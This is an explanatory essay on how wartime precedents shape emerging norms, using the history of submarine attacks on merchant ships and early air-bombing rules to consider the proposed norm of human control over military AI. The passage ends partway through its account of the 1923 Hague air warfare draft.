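# How early wartime precedents weaken new norms on military AI

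## What norms are and how use in war can change them

Military uses of artificial intelligence (AI) range from software that suggests targets to weapons that find and attack targets on their own. Since 2013 governments have debated limits on the more autonomous weapons, mostly in Geneva under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), but have not agreed on a binding rule. The debate centres on a proposed norm of human control, under which people must make decisions to use force, or at least be able to meaningfully shape and stop them.

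While diplomats discuss what armies may do with AI, armies are already using it in war and showing one another what it can do. The political scientist Ingvild Bode, whom Ruigrok (2026) interviewed for *How AI is reshaping the rules of war*, recalls that the subject seemed like science fiction when her research project on it began in 2020. By April 2026 she was pointing to its use in the wars in Ukraine and Iran. New rules might restrain how armies use AI, but that use might equally determine how strict any rule can be. Countries used submarines, bomber aircraft and poison gas in war before the rules for them had settled, and some of those rules held up better than others.

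A norm is a shared expectation about how states ought to behave, whether or not it is written into law. A norm is emerging when some states promote it but most have neither accepted it nor built it into their own rules. It consolidates when states widely accept it, can tell clearly what it requires, and face consequences for breaking it openly. A precedent is an act in war that others later treat as acceptable by citing it, copying it or simply not objecting to it.

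Expectations can't be observed directly, so Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, look for evidence of norms in what governments say. Breaking a norm brings disapproval, and governments that mean to break one tend to explain why. In the 1990s, the United States gave reasons why it had to keep using landmines in South Korea, which it would not have needed to do without a growing norm against them. This test suits the study of war because officials' statements can show that a norm exists even when their state uses a weapon the norm prohibits.

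### How norms grow, and how strong they get

Finnemore and Sikkink divide the life of a norm into three stages. During emergence, a few committed people try to persuade governments, usually with an organisation behind them. Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker, saw the aftermath of the battle of Solferino in 1859, decided that armies should treat the wounded and their medics as neutral, and helped to found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). If enough governments agree, a cascade follows, in which others adopt the norm quickly, often without pressure at home, because they want to look legitimate and fit in and their leaders want to be well thought of. The final stage is internalisation, when people stop arguing about the norm, just as few now discuss whether medics deserve protection in war.

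A norm reaches a tipping point between emergence and cascade, rarely before about one third of all states have adopted it. Votes for women are the best-documented case. Twenty states, roughly a third of those then existing, had given women the vote by 1930, 82 years after the Seneca Falls Convention of 1848, and some forty-eight more followed in the next twenty years. The campaign against landmines moved much faster. Sixty states supported a ban by May 1997, and by Finnemore and Sikkink's count 124 had joined the treaty by December. The one-third figure is a pattern seen in a few campaigns, and Finnemore and Sikkink concede that nobody had explained why norms tip where they do.

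It also matters which states are in the third. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state "critical" if the norm cannot achieve its purpose without it. France and Britain were critical to the landmine ban because they made landmines, while a country that neither made nor used them was not. Not every critical state has to join, and the cascade happened even though the United States stayed out of the landmine treaty. For weapons that only a handful of countries can build, though, having too few critical states may be a worse problem than having too few states overall. Bode and Huelss (2018), *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations*, lists 22 governments that were calling for a ban on autonomous weapons as of November 2017, and none of them is a major developer.

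Many campaigns never reach the tipping point. The temperance movement did not, though it shared many organisers with the movement for women's suffrage. Writing a norm into treaties and organisations helps because it defines what counts as a violation and gives states a procedure for punishing violations together. A norm that is still emerging when war breaks out therefore tends to have few adherents, no agreed wording and no such procedure.

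The stage a norm has reached is only a rough guide to its strength. The political scientist Jeffrey Legro proposed a finer measure in 1997, norm robustness, and tried it on eight wartime cases. It has three criteria:

- Specificity is how precisely the norm tells states what they may and may not do. A ban on lasers designed to blind people is specific; a duty to fight humanely is not.
- Durability is how long the norm has been in force and how well it has come through challenges. The protection of army medics has lasted since the 1860s, through many violations.
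- Concordance is how widely states endorse the norm. A treaty that nearly every government has ratified scores high, and a pact among a few neighbours scores low.

Durability and concordance take time to develop, so an emerging norm will nearly always have little of either. Specificity is the only criterion that negotiators can supply before a war starts. Anyone using these criteria has to score a norm on what states said and signed before the war. Otherwise the argument is circular, because the norm's failure becomes the evidence for the weakness that is supposed to explain it. Finnemore and Sikkink separate a norm's strength from changes in behaviour for much the same reason.

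### Why the words around a breach matter

Some norms become binding law without a treaty. Customary international law is unwritten law that forms when states consistently act in a certain way and believe the law requires it. It binds every state except those that persistently objected while a rule was forming, and much of the law of war rests on it. The ICRC analysed state practice and legal belief across the world for its 2005 study of these rules, as described in its *Twenty years on* (2025).

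Customary international law requires both a widespread practice and a belief among states that the practice is a matter of law. In its *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018), the UN's International Law Commission treats practice without that belief as non-binding usage, and belief without practice as aspiration. An army that picked its targets with AI every day for ten years would not create a legal right to do so by repetition alone. Lawyers would also consider what other states thought of the practice. A state's silence can count as acceptance if it knew of the act, was in a position to react, and the circumstances called for a protest. Silence carries more weight when the act directly harmed the silent state's interests.

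In its 1986 judgment in *Nicaragua v. United States*, the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, considered how a breach affects a rule. Nicaragua had complained of American support for rebels fighting its government, and the United States claimed collective self-defence, an existing exception to the rule against the use of force. The Court held that, whether or not this defence was justified, the effect of offering it was "to confirm rather than to weaken the rule". A government that claims an exception accepts that the rule exists. The same reasoning applies when a government excuses an act as a reprisal, a normally unlawful act done in answer to an enemy's unlawful act in order to make the enemy stop. Denial and condemnation work in a similar way. The ICRC's *Customary international humanitarian law* gives the example of attacks on civilians, where the accused party denies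 the facts or says the harm was unintentional, other governments criticise it, and everyone involved assumes that the prohibition applies.

The Court allowed, however, that the law itself could start to change if a state openly relied on a new right, or on an exception without precedent, and other states shared its view in principle. It found that this had not happened. American officials had given political reasons for intervening in other countries, but their only legal claim was the established right of self-defence. A norm is therefore in danger when a government says it was entitled to act as it did and other governments agree or say nothing.

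Stimmer (2025), in *Alternate Endings of Norm Contestation*, treats silence as indecision while several interpretations of a norm are still competing, and as tacit approval once one interpretation is likely to win or has no clear rival. Stimmer also splits disputes over a norm into two parts, the rule that governs the situation (the "frame") and the action that follows from it (the "claim"). For example, one government may argue that the ban on torture obliges another to stop waterboarding prisoners. If the second government accepts the ban but denies that it covers waterboarding, the two still share a frame, which Stimmer argues is what keeps a norm stable. Agreement on the action alone is less stable. If governments all accept that a particular strike should go ahead but disagree about which rule permits it, they have no common expectation to hold one another to next time.

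This reasoning fits best where states already recognise the rule. The Court was considering such a rule, and Stimmer writes about well-established law such as the prohibition on the use of force. An emerging norm is more vulnerable. A government that never accepted it may see no need to deny or excuse a violation, and other states' silence may mean only that they are undecided. Yet the landmine case shows that a powerful state can offer excuses even when a norm is new, so the presence or absence of excuses is one of the more revealing parts of a war's record.

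AI adds another difficulty, because governments can protest only what they know about. Anyone can see that a ship has sunk, but outsiders can seldom tell whether a person or a program picked a target, and sometimes they do not know what a weapon can do. South Korea has used a sentry gun, the SGR-A1, on its border with the North, and Bode and Huelss could not establish how easily its operators could switch it to fire on its own. Other governments' silence about a practice they cannot see is therefore poor evidence that they accept it.

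### Norms that nobody debated

Bode and Huelss argue that the standard account leaves out one way in which norms arise. In the life cycle, norms come from public argument, as campaigners persuade and diplomats negotiate. Bode and Huelss think that armies also make norms by developing, testing, training with and using weapons, often before anyone has debated those norms. They distinguish fundamental norms, which concern what is right (human rights, for instance), from procedural norms, which concern what works in an organisation, such as efficiency or obedience to orders. They suggest that procedural norms can shape fundamental ones, although scholars usually assume that procedures carry out principles. A routine that solves a military problem can spread until officers regard it as the ordinary way of doing things, and they eventually treat its practical merits as the reason it is right.

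The 2018 article's main example is the American use of armed drones against suspected terrorists. The practice fell well short of customary law because it was not dense enough and lacked the necessary legal belief, but it still created a status quo that critics found harder to challenge. Supporters pointed to "surgical" accuracy and the safety of American troops, and in a 2013 poll 75 per cent of American voters approved of drone strikes on people and targets that threatened the country. A poll in one country does not establish an international norm, and the article is more a research programme than a completed test.

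Scholars also disagree about method. Finnemore and Sikkink separate norms from behaviour so that they can ask whether one affects the other. If a norm can emerge from behaviour that has become normal, any common practice could count as a norm, and the claim that use creates norms would be true by definition. Researchers can avoid this by requiring evidence beyond repetition, such as other armies citing the practice as a reason for their own conduct, or negotiators narrowing a definition until it excludes the practice. Bode described a possible example to Ruigrok. China at first backed calls for a treaty banning some AI weapons, but the prohibitions it proposed were so narrow that they left out much of what armies were already doing. Practice may have shaped the norm in this case, or the government may have been protecting its own programmes, as it would have done anyway.

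### Human control on paper and in fact

How much wartime use can weaken human control depends partly on the type of system. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The US Department of Defense adopted a similar definition in 2012. In its 2017 doctrine, the British Ministry of Defence reserved the word "autonomous" for systems able to understand higher-level intent. Bode and Huelss remark that this bar is so high that it arguably excludes the systems that pose the near-term problem. An AI decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets for a person to approve, and does not itself attack them.

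A rule of human control matters for software that recommends targets as well as for weapons, even though a person always makes the decision when using such software. Suppose the rule requires a human to approve every attack, and a program proposes forty buildings, each with a score. The officer on duty has half a minute per building, cannot see what the scores are based on, and approves all forty. The army has followed the letter of the rule, but the officer has contributed very little to the decisions. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking, makes this outcome more likely. With an hour for each building and the underlying evidence on the screen, the same officer could be fully in control, so the problem is not inherent in the software. The roboticist Noel Sharkey has set out five levels of human supervision. They include a person deliberating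 over a specific target before an attack, a person choosing from a program's list, and a program selecting the target and giving a person limited time to veto it.

The same thing can happen with weapons. According to Bode, the supervisor of some air defence systems has as little as ten seconds to approve or reject a target, which is hardly enough time to check it independently.

This is a hard case for the principle in *Nicaragua*. A government that answers criticism by saying "a human approved the strike" appeals to the norm and, by the Court's reasoning, confirms that it exists. But the government may also have lowered what the norm requires. The norm of human control can weaken in this way without anyone publicly rejecting it. The American directive of 2012 requires only that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", and armies' everyday practice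 is likely to determine what such loose wording means.

### What early use might do

Early use of a weapon cannot by itself explain what happens to the rules for it. A paper in Princeton's *CISS academic colloquium series* compares submarines and poison gas, which were both condemned as barbaric when they were used in the First World War. Later attempts to ban gas succeeded, while attempts to ban submarines failed. The paper attributes the difference to how the belligerents talked about and used each weapon, and how far institutions adopted the rules.

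The most familiar account is that early use in war destroys new norms. States begin to share an expectation, one of them breaks it under the pressure of war, others copy the violation or retaliate in kind, and the expectation does not recover. If this account is right, we would expect governments to have been sincerely committed to the norm before the war and to offer fewer excuses for violating it as the war goes on.

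On a more sceptical view, early use only reveals which norms states never shared. The rule looked like a norm because nobody had yet had a reason to break it, and the war exposed reservations that had been there from the start. Afterwards, it is hard to tell whether the war destroyed a norm or showed that there had never been one, because the rule has collapsed either way. Evidence from before the fighting can help distinguish the two, such as whether the critical states had signed, whether they had agreed what the words meant, and whether they had ever kept the rule against their own interests. The International Law Commission gives extra weight to practice that goes against a state's clear interests, since keeping a convenient rule is weak evidence that a state accepts it.

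Early use might also create the norm. *Most humane of all weapons*, a study of American air power, argues, contrary to the usual account of precision bombing, that air-force officers between the world wars adopted the language of sparing civilians to justify a doctrine they were already building. It argues that their commitment to precision strengthened the norm of discrimination between civilians and military targets but also changed it, so that the norm came to depend more on whether the targeting process was precise than on how many civilians died. If use creates norms in this way, the standard governments later settle on should resemble what their armies had already chosen to do, and talk of restraint should appear at the same time as the weapon or after it.

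## Submarine attacks on merchant ships, 1899 to 1946

Germany broke the customary protection of merchant ships in the First World War. Governments wrote that protection into a treaty in the 1930s, and almost every major navy broke it again in the Second World War. Because governments had signed these promises before 1939, historians can ask how sincerely they made them, and so whether the second war destroyed a norm or exposed reservations that governments had held all along.

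### A rule made for surface ships

Under nineteenth-century customary law, a warship could attack an enemy warship without warning but had to treat a merchant ship as civilian property with a civilian crew, even if it flew the enemy's flag. Robertson's *U.S. Policy on Targeting Enemy Merchant Shipping* describes the procedure. The warship signalled the merchant ship to stop and sent men aboard to inspect its papers and cargo, a step known as visit and search. If they had grounds to seize the ship, they took it into port, where a prize court ruled on the capture. They could sink it only in special circumstances, usually when they could not bring it in, and only after moving everyone on board and the ship's papers to a place of safety. A ship that refused to stop or resisted the search lost this protection.

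A cruiser could do all this at little risk. A submarine of 1914 had to come to the surface, where it was slow and its thin hull could barely survive a hit. It carried a few dozen men, too few to sail captured ships home, and had no room for passengers. The merchant ship might ram it or, if armed, open fire. Otto Kranzbühler, the German naval lawyer who later defended Admiral Karl Dönitz at Nuremberg, told the court that a single shell was nearly always fatal to a submarine but did a merchant ship little harm. He added that a merchant ship could radio a submarine's position and bring aircraft to attack it within minutes. Fenrick's *Comments on Sally V. and W. Thomas Mallison's Paper* reproduces both arguments. A submarine that obeyed the rule gave up concealment, which was the main reason for building one.

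Submarine commanders could still obey the rules in favourable conditions. Lothar von Arnauld de la Perière sank more ships than any other submarine commander in history, most of them in the First World War by surfacing, ordering the crew into their boats and using his gun. This worked against lone, lightly armed ships, but his enemies could make it much more dangerous by arming merchant ships or sailing them in convoy.

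### The first precedent, 1899 to 1918

Russia proposed a ban on submarines at the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, when hardly any navy had a useful one. According to Mallison's *Studies in the Law of Naval Warfare*, five states favoured the ban with unspecified reservations, and five more, including Britain and Germany, would accept it only if everyone did. Nine voted against, and three abstained, including Russia. Several smaller powers wanted submarines as a cheap way to defend their ports, and the Dutch delegate called the submarine "the weapon of the weak". The United States also opposed the ban. Secretary of State John Hay had told its delegates that such agreements might not survive the temptations of war, and that one powerful dissenter could make them worthless.

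Delegates in 1899 thought of submarines as coastal defence craft, as Robertson points out, so they did not debate attacks on merchant ships. The second Hague conference, in 1907, required only that torpedoes become harmless if they missed. When war began in 1914, submarines were therefore limited by the old custom that navies had worked out for surface ships.

Britain declared the whole North Sea a military area on 2 November 1914, calling this a reprisal for German violations. Germany answered on 4 February 1915 with a war zone around the British Isles. Its decree, printed in *Some Questions of International Law in the European War*, announced that from 18 February German forces would destroy every enemy merchant ship they met there, even if they could not always save the people on board. The German Admiralty warned that neutral ships would be in danger too, because the British government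 had ordered its ships to misuse neutral flags. Both governments excused their actions by pointing to the enemy's conduct. By the reasoning of the *Nicaragua* judgment, that amounts to admitting that a rule existed.

Britain also tried to punish submarine crews who broke the rules on attacking merchant ships. Early in the First World War, it held the 39 survivors of two German submarines apart from other prisoners, some of them in solitary confinement. Germany put the same number of British army officers in solitary confinement, and Britain gave up the policy. Germany also captured Charles Fryatt, a British merchant captain who had tried to ram a submarine, and executed him by firing squad after a court martial condemned him as an unlawful combatant.

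The neutrals had more success for a time. On 7 May 1915 a German submarine sank the British liner *Lusitania*, killing nearly 1,200 people, 128 of them Americans. Under pressure from Washington, Germany tightened its orders and in September halted the campaign around Britain. It gave up less than it might seem, because merchant shipping losses until then had only about equalled new construction, according to the historian Paul Halpern, cited in 1914-1918-online's *Submarines and Prize Law*. Germany tried again on 1 March 1916 with 52 operational submarines. This time it cited the arming of British merchant ships and ordered commanders to spare passenger liners. The Dutch protested strongly. After a submarine torpedoed the French ferry *Sussex* with Americans aboard, the United States threatened to break off relations, and in May Germany promised to follow the old rules.

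Germany broke that promise on 1 February 1917. Its navy's leaders had calculated that unrestricted sinkings would force Britain to make peace within about five months, before American help could matter. The United States broke off relations two days later and declared war in April. Brazil, which had lost several ships to submarines, followed in October. Henry Stimson, the American secretary of state, told a naval conference in 1930 that the submarine threat was "what finally determined" his country's entry. He was arguing for the abolition of submarines at the time, and Germany's secret offer of an alliance to Mexico had also inflamed American opinion, but the campaign had clearly harmed Germany. Other navies noticed that it had also brought Britain close to defeat.

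### Rewriting the rule, 1919 to 1937

The peace treaties forbade Germany and its allies to own submarines. Douglas (1974), in *The Submarine and The Washington Conference of 1921*, finds that in other countries, naval interest in what submarines could do had largely overcome the moral indignation of 1918 within three years.

At the Washington conference, Britain proposed abolishing submarines and offered to scrap its own fleet of a hundred, the largest in the world. Britain depended on imported food, so it had an obvious reason to want submarines abolished. Lord Lee, the minister in charge of the Royal Navy, said that they had sunk more than 12 million tons of merchant shipping and killed 20,000 non-combatants. France, which had a weaker surface fleet, insisted on the right to 90,000 tons of submarines. Its spokesman, Admiral de Bon, argued that German submarines would have sunk fewer ships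 if they had followed the rules, but would certainly still have sunk some. An advisory committee to the American delegation also opposed abolition, though it predicted that the public's sense of fair play would bring down any administration that tried to wage unlimited submarine warfare.

The former secretary of state Elihu Root then drafted a treaty. A submarine that could not capture a merchant ship lawfully had to let it go, and anyone who broke the rules would face trial "as if for an act of piracy", even if he had acted under orders. In another article, the powers accepted a complete ban among themselves on using submarines to destroy commerce. All five powers at the conference agreed to the text, but France did not ratify it and it never took effect.

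The Italian delegate, Carlo Schanzer, had asked for a definition of "merchant ship". Root replied that no term in international law was better understood and that definitions would only weaken it. Italy put on record that it took the term to mean unarmed ships. A separate treaty from the same conference allowed states to strengthen the decks of their merchant ships in peacetime so that they could mount guns in war. Diplomats in 1922 could already see the question of whether an armed ship still counted as a merchant ship, but they left it open, and the rule's application later depended on the answer.

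By the London naval conference of 1930, the United States had come to support abolishing submarines. France and Japan refused, and Italy would agree only if all the other naval powers did too and everyone drastically cut their other forces. Stimson warned that any state with submarines would feel a strong and "perhaps irresistible" temptation to use them against merchant ships. As a compromise, the five powers agreed on Article 22 of the London Naval Treaty, which set two rules. First, submarines must follow the same law as surface ships when dealing with merchant ships. Second, no warship may sink a merchant ship before putting its passengers, crew and papers in a place of safety, unless the merchant ship persistently refuses to stop or actively resists visit or search. Lifeboats count as a place of safety only if land or another ship is close enough, in the weather at the time, to make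 the people in them safe.

The powers did not revive Root's criminal penalties. In a speech that the Nuremberg Trials Project has put online, Kranzbühler emphasized this omission and inferred that the powers had concluded that penal law could not solve the problems of naval war. The powers still had not defined a merchant ship, and they did not mention war zones, although both sides had used them.

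Most of the 1930 treaty expired at the end of 1936, but Article 22 had no time limit. The five powers restated it in the London Protocol of November 1936 and invited others to join. Germany was the first to accept. By the outbreak of war in 1939 the Protocol had 48 parties (11 signatories and 37 states that joined later), including every major naval power. Few new norms have had such precise wording and broad support, but, as Stimson's warning shows, a government that signed this one was unusually open about expecting it to fail.

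The Protocol soon faced a test in 1937, when submarines showing no flag sank neutral merchant ships in the Mediterranean during the Spanish Civil War. The submarines were Italian, though Mussolini's government denied it. In September Britain, France and other states met at Nyon in Switzerland and agreed that any submarine attacking a neutral ship in breach of the Protocol should be "counter-attacked and, if possible, destroyed". The Council of the League of Nations condemned the attacks as repugnant to the conscience of civilised nations. British and French warships began patrols, and the sinkings nearly stopped, although Italy had begun winding down its campaign while diplomats were arranging the conference.

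Nyon is the best evidence that the norm had some force. Governments invoked a text less than a year old and backed it with warships, and Italy hid its attacks. But the norm was easy to uphold in this case, because the patrolling navies far outmatched the submarines and Italy, which was interfering in another country's civil war, could stop without endangering itself.

### Germany's six weeks, and Britain's seven months

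When Germany entered the war in September 1939, its submarine commanders had orders to obey the Protocol, which the navy had written into their prize code (Mallison and Mallison, *The Naval Practices of Belligerents in World War II*). Dönitz, who commanded the submarines, testified at Nuremberg that he had trained his crews for commerce warfare under those limits (Naval History and Heritage Command, *The Trial of Admiral Doenitz*). Hitler wanted the limits observed because he hoped that Britain and France would make peace once Poland had fallen, and because he did not want to bring the United States into the war, as Germany had done in 1917.

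On 3 September 1939, hours after Britain declared war, the submarine U-30 torpedoed the British liner *Athenia*, killing more than a hundred people. Its commander had mistaken the liner for an armed auxiliary cruiser. Hitler forbade further attacks on passenger liners, German officials denied responsibility, and the submarine command altered the boat's log to hide the attack. This response suggests that the German government still believed in the norm. The British Admiralty, however, took the sinking as a sign that Germany had returned to the unrestricted submarine warfare of 1917, and pressed on with convoys and with arming merchant ships.

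Admiral Erich Raeder, the head of the German navy, and Dönitz pressed Hitler to lift the limits, and he did so in stages:

- In late September he let submarines sink or seize any merchant ship that used its radio after they had ordered it to stop.
- On 30 September the navy dropped the prize rules in the North Sea.
- On 2 October it allowed attacks without warning on ships sailing without lights off the British and French coasts, and two days later it widened the area far into the Atlantic.
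- On 17 October it permitted attacks without warning on all enemy merchant ships. Liners kept some protection until November.

The early steps relied on something the merchant ship did, such as sending a radio message or putting out its lights, which German lawyers could describe as resistance under the Protocol, but the last step relied only on whose ship it was. Raeder went further in a private memorandum that October, writing that a measure promising decisive success should go ahead even if existing international law did not cover it.

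British preparations made the German case easier to argue. In 1938 the Admiralty gave merchant captains a handbook that said they could fire first on any submarine, even one that had not yet attacked, if the enemy adopted a policy of sinking without warning. The Admiralty later told them that the enemy had done so. On 1 October 1939 it announced that it had ordered merchant ships to ram submarines if possible, and by then the ships were also reporting the positions of any submarines they saw. These precautions were sensible given Britain's experience in 1917, but they made merchant ships part of the naval defence. In this way, a precedent from one war can weaken a rule in the next before anyone breaks the rule again.

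Legro attributes Germany's decision to sink merchant ships without warning largely to its navy's long-standing belief in submarine warfare against trade. Military necessity does not explain Germany's haste very well. It had only 26 submarines that could operate in the Atlantic, and could keep perhaps a third of those on patrol at once. That force was too small to starve Britain in 1939, with or without the rules, and sinking without warning risked ending US neutrality.

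Britain did not respond in kind for seven months. In December 1939 the British submarine *Salmon* sighted the German liner *Bremen*, but its commander held fire because he did not think the liner was a lawful target. When Germany invaded Norway in April 1940, the Admiralty told its submarines to sink German ships without warning in the Skagerrak, the strait between Norway and Denmark. Churchill told the House of Commons on 8 May that they could attack any German ship by day and any ship by night. Kranzbühler later remarked that this went beyond the German order in one respect, because it allowed attacks on neutral ships sailing with their lights on.

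These months are evidence against the idea that one side's violation automatically leads the other to violate the rule too. They are weaker evidence that Britain was attached to the rule, because it gave up little by obeying it. The Royal Navy's surface blockade had already stopped most German overseas trade, so British submarines had few merchant ships to sink. Britain abandoned its restraint within days once German troops and supplies were crossing the Skagerrak.

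### The American order of 7 December 1941

On the day of the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, the US Chief of Naval Operations sent the Pacific Fleet a secret message: "EXECUTE AGAINST JAPAN UNRESTRICTED AIR AND SUBMARINE WARFARE." He sent it even though every American submarine carried a booklet of instructions requiring it to follow the London Protocol. The United States had gone to war in 1917 largely over unrestricted submarine warfare. The advisory committee of 1921 had predicted that an administration would fall if it adopted the practice, but none did.

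Theodore Roscoe wrote in his semi-official history of 1949 that the navy presented the order as a reprisal, but that military need mattered more. The timing supports him, because the order went out before Washington could have seen any pattern in how Japanese submarines were treating merchant ships. Fenrick also cites the historian J. E. Talbott, who argued that the navy had made the decision some time before Pearl Harbor, as a result of earlier decisions to build long-range submarines and to plan for economic warfare. If Talbott is right, the German precedent of 1939 did not cause the American decision, though it must have made it easier to defend.

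Because the order was secret, neutral ships had no warning of it. Few were at risk, since the only important neutral traffic in the area was Soviet, and American submarines usually let Soviet ships pass.

### The judgment on Dönitz

The International Military Tribunal at Nuremberg, made up of American, British, French and Soviet judges, tried Dönitz on three counts: planning aggressive war, waging it, and war crimes. The war crimes count included unrestricted submarine warfare in breach of the 1936 Protocol. In 1946 the Tribunal acquitted him of planning aggressive war, convicted him on the other two counts and sentenced him to ten years in prison.

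The judges distinguished between the merchant ships of Germany's enemies and those of neutrals. They did not find Dönitz guilty for the campaign against British armed merchant ships, because Britain had armed them, escorted many in convoy, and ordered them to report submarines and ram them. In Fenrick's view, this effectively cleared him of guilt for attacks on all enemy merchant ships, since the belligerents generally used such ships in the same way.

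The Tribunal ruled differently on neutral ships. Dönitz had ordered submarines to sink them without warning inside the zones that Germany had proclaimed, and the Tribunal found this unlawful. It reasoned that governments had known of such zones from the First World War when they wrote the rules of 1922, 1930 and 1936, yet had made no exception for them. Kranzbühler, however, had argued that if the powers had meant to abolish so well known a practice, they would at least have discussed it, and the minutes showed no sign that they had. He also argued that the law of naval war changes gradually, as new methods first appear "in the guise of reprisals" and states then come to use them without that excuse and accept them as legitimate.

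Mallison and Mallison think the Tribunal got the facts about neutral ships wrong. From 1940 Britain refused port facilities throughout the Commonwealth to any ship without a British warrant, so most neutral shipping in the Atlantic was serving the Allied war effort, often in the same convoys as British ships. The Mallisons would protect only neutral ships trading between neutral countries. This is a strong argument against treating all neutrals alike, but it leaves a neutral crew with no safe course if one belligerent can coerce it into service and the other can then sink its ship for serving.

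The Tribunal also found that Dönitz had broken the rules on rescue. In a standing order from the first winter of the war, he had told commanders to pick up no survivors and to care only for their own boats. In September 1942 the submarine U-156 sank the troopship *Laconia*, discovered that it was carrying some 1,800 Italian prisoners, and broadcast an uncoded appeal for help, promising not to attack ships that came. Several German submarines joined the rescue. On 16 September an American bomber attacked U-156 while it was towing lifeboats and displaying a red cross. The next day Dönitz forbade all rescue attempts. The Tribunal did not convict him over this second order, but it judged that the order's ambiguous wording deserved the strongest censure.

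The judges found these breaches but did not base the sentence on them. They cited the British order, announced on 8 May 1940, to sink ships on sight in the Skagerrak, and Admiral Chester Nimitz's answers to written questions about the war in the Pacific, where he had commanded the US Pacific Fleet. Harbin's *Sinking the “Fellowship of the Sea”* describes how the court got these answers. Kranzbühler found a book on the Pacific war in an American library and asked to question Nimitz in writing, and the American judge, Francis Biddle, insisted that the court allow it. Nimitz replied that the United States had waged unrestricted submarine warfare in the Pacific from its first day in the war, and that American submarines generally did not rescue enemy survivors if doing so put the submarine in undue additional danger or kept it from its further mission.

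Fenrick calls this the only known successful use in a war crimes trial of the plea *tu quoque*, the argument that the accuser did the same. The judgment had a mixed effect on the norm. The judges did not treat Allied practice as having changed the law, and they recorded a conviction. But a norm also depends on violations having consequences, and the court imposed no penalty for breaking the rule because the victors had broken it too.

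### What remained of the rules

No party has repudiated the London Protocol, and in the 1970s Tonga and Fiji confirmed that they were bound by it. During the war, the belligerents defended their sinkings as reprisals or argued that the enemy's ships no longer counted as merchant ships under the Protocol. Robertson infers from this that they still regarded the rules as in force, but lawyers continue to dispute whether anything more than the text survives.

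The ban on killing survivors in the water weakened less, although both sides violated it. The crew of the American submarine *Wahoo* appear to have killed large numbers of survivors from a Japanese troop transport in 1943. But Fenrick finds no one suggesting that such attacks should become lawful, and a British court convicted a German flotilla commander, Moehle, who had briefed his captains with examples that approved of killing survivors.

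The warning rule survived mainly because of its exceptions, which later manuals spelled out. The US Navy's 1955 manual allowed attacks without warning on enemy merchant ships that sailed in convoy, assisted enemy intelligence, or carried guns that the enemy had used or meant to use offensively. Its 1987 handbook dropped the condition about offensive use, so any armament was enough, though a more recent edition exempts weapons needed only against pirates or terrorists. The 1987 edition also added a broader exception. If the enemy has built its merchant shipping into its war effort, a submarine need not make the crew safe first when doing so would put the submarine in imminent danger or "otherwise preclude mission accomplishment". Robertson, discussing the parallel list for surface warships, concludes that the Protocol now restrains a captain only when the merchant ship is defenceless and sinking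 it without warning would bring no clear military advantage.

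## Bombing of cities from the air, 1899 to 1977

Governments first agreed to limit bombing from the air in 1899, four years before the Wright brothers flew. By 1939 every major navy had accepted the London Protocol on submarines, but the powers about to fight one another had no treaty in force on air warfare. Without such a treaty, it is harder to tell whether the Second World War destroyed a norm against bombing cities or states had never shared one.

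### A ban with an expiry date

The Hague Peace Conference of 1899 prohibited dropping explosives "from balloons, or by other new methods of a similar nature". Delegates first favoured a permanent ban, but William Crozier, an American army captain, persuaded them to limit it to five years. He argued that nobody could yet aim a bomb from a balloon, but that a better aircraft might one day hit decisive targets and shorten a war. According to the text published by the ICRC, the declaration bound its parties only against one another and stopped applying once a non-party joined the war. It expired in September 1905.

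The conference of 1907 renewed the ban until the close of a third conference, which never met. By 1907 France and Germany were flying airships. Those two countries, Italy, Japan and Russia did not join the renewed ban, according to lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (XIV) on Explosives from Balloons, 1907* (1907), an entry in a Swedish legal database. Delegates had more success in extending an older rule of land warfare, which prohibited bombarding undefended towns, by adding the words "by whatever means" to cover aircraft.

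In November 1911, during Italy's war with the Ottoman Empire over Libya, Lieutenant Giulio Gavotti dropped small bombs by hand on the oasis of Ain Zara. *The Law of Air Warfare* (Guisández Gómez, 1998) traces the later importance of military aviation to this raid. Italy broke no promise, because it had not joined the 1907 declaration.

Both sides bombed cities in the First World War, though on a small scale. German airships and aeroplanes killed roughly 1,300 to 1,400 people in Britain, and Allied raids killed about 750 in Germany. Governments already defended such raids as retaliation. In June 1916, French airmen bombed Karlsruhe in reprisal for a raid on the French town of Bar-le-Duc. They hit a crowd at a circus and killed 120 people, more than half of them children.

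The rule on undefended towns gave airmen little guidance. A single anti-aircraft gun arguably made a town "defended", and airmen were not trying to capture towns. Officers and lawyers began to ask instead whether a target was a "military objective". But a Greco-German arbitration tribunal still applied the old rules between 1927 and 1930. Guisández Gómez reports that it condemned Germany for its 1916 air raids on Salonica and Bucharest, citing the ban on bombarding undefended towns and the duty to give warning.

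### The Hague draft of 1923

The Washington conference of 1921–22 set up a commission of jurists to study new weapons. Lawyers and military advisers from the United States, Britain, France, Italy, Japan and the Netherlands met at The Hague from December 1922 to February 1923. They drafted rules for both radio and aircraft, and the air rules form the second part of the ICRC's *Rules concerning the Control of Wireless Telegraphy in Time of War* (1923).

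Article 22 forbade bombing for the purpose of terrorising civilians. Article 24 allowed attacks only on a military objective, defined as one whose destruction would give the attacker "an obvious military advantage". It listed the permitted targets: military forces, works and depots, important and well-known arms factories, and transport lines in military use. Whether airmen could bomb one of these targets also depended on where it was. They could bomb an arms factory alone in open country. If the factory was in a crowded city far from the fighting, and they could hit it only by bombing the population indiscriminately, they had to refrain. If the city was next to the battlefield and held enough troops to justify the attack, they could bomb the city after considering the danger to civilians.

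Alexander (2007) traces the legal idea of the civilian that underlies these rules to the First World War. Before then, lawyers saw the people of an enemy country as citizens who shared its fate and deserved little protection. The war and its propaganda turned them into a "civilian population" that was essential enough to the war effort to be attacked but also vulnerable and in need of protection.

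Delegates argued hardest over targets away from the front. The Dutch and Japanese wanted to ban all bombing of towns outside the battle area. Italy would allow it only if civilians suffered no harm at all. *The 1923 Hague Rules of Air Warfare* (Hanke 1993) quotes the Italian proposal, which required pilots to abstain if they could not be sure of that. The Americans preferred to let commanders weigh a target's importance against the danger to civilians. The commission settled on banning "undiscriminating" bombardment but did not define the word.

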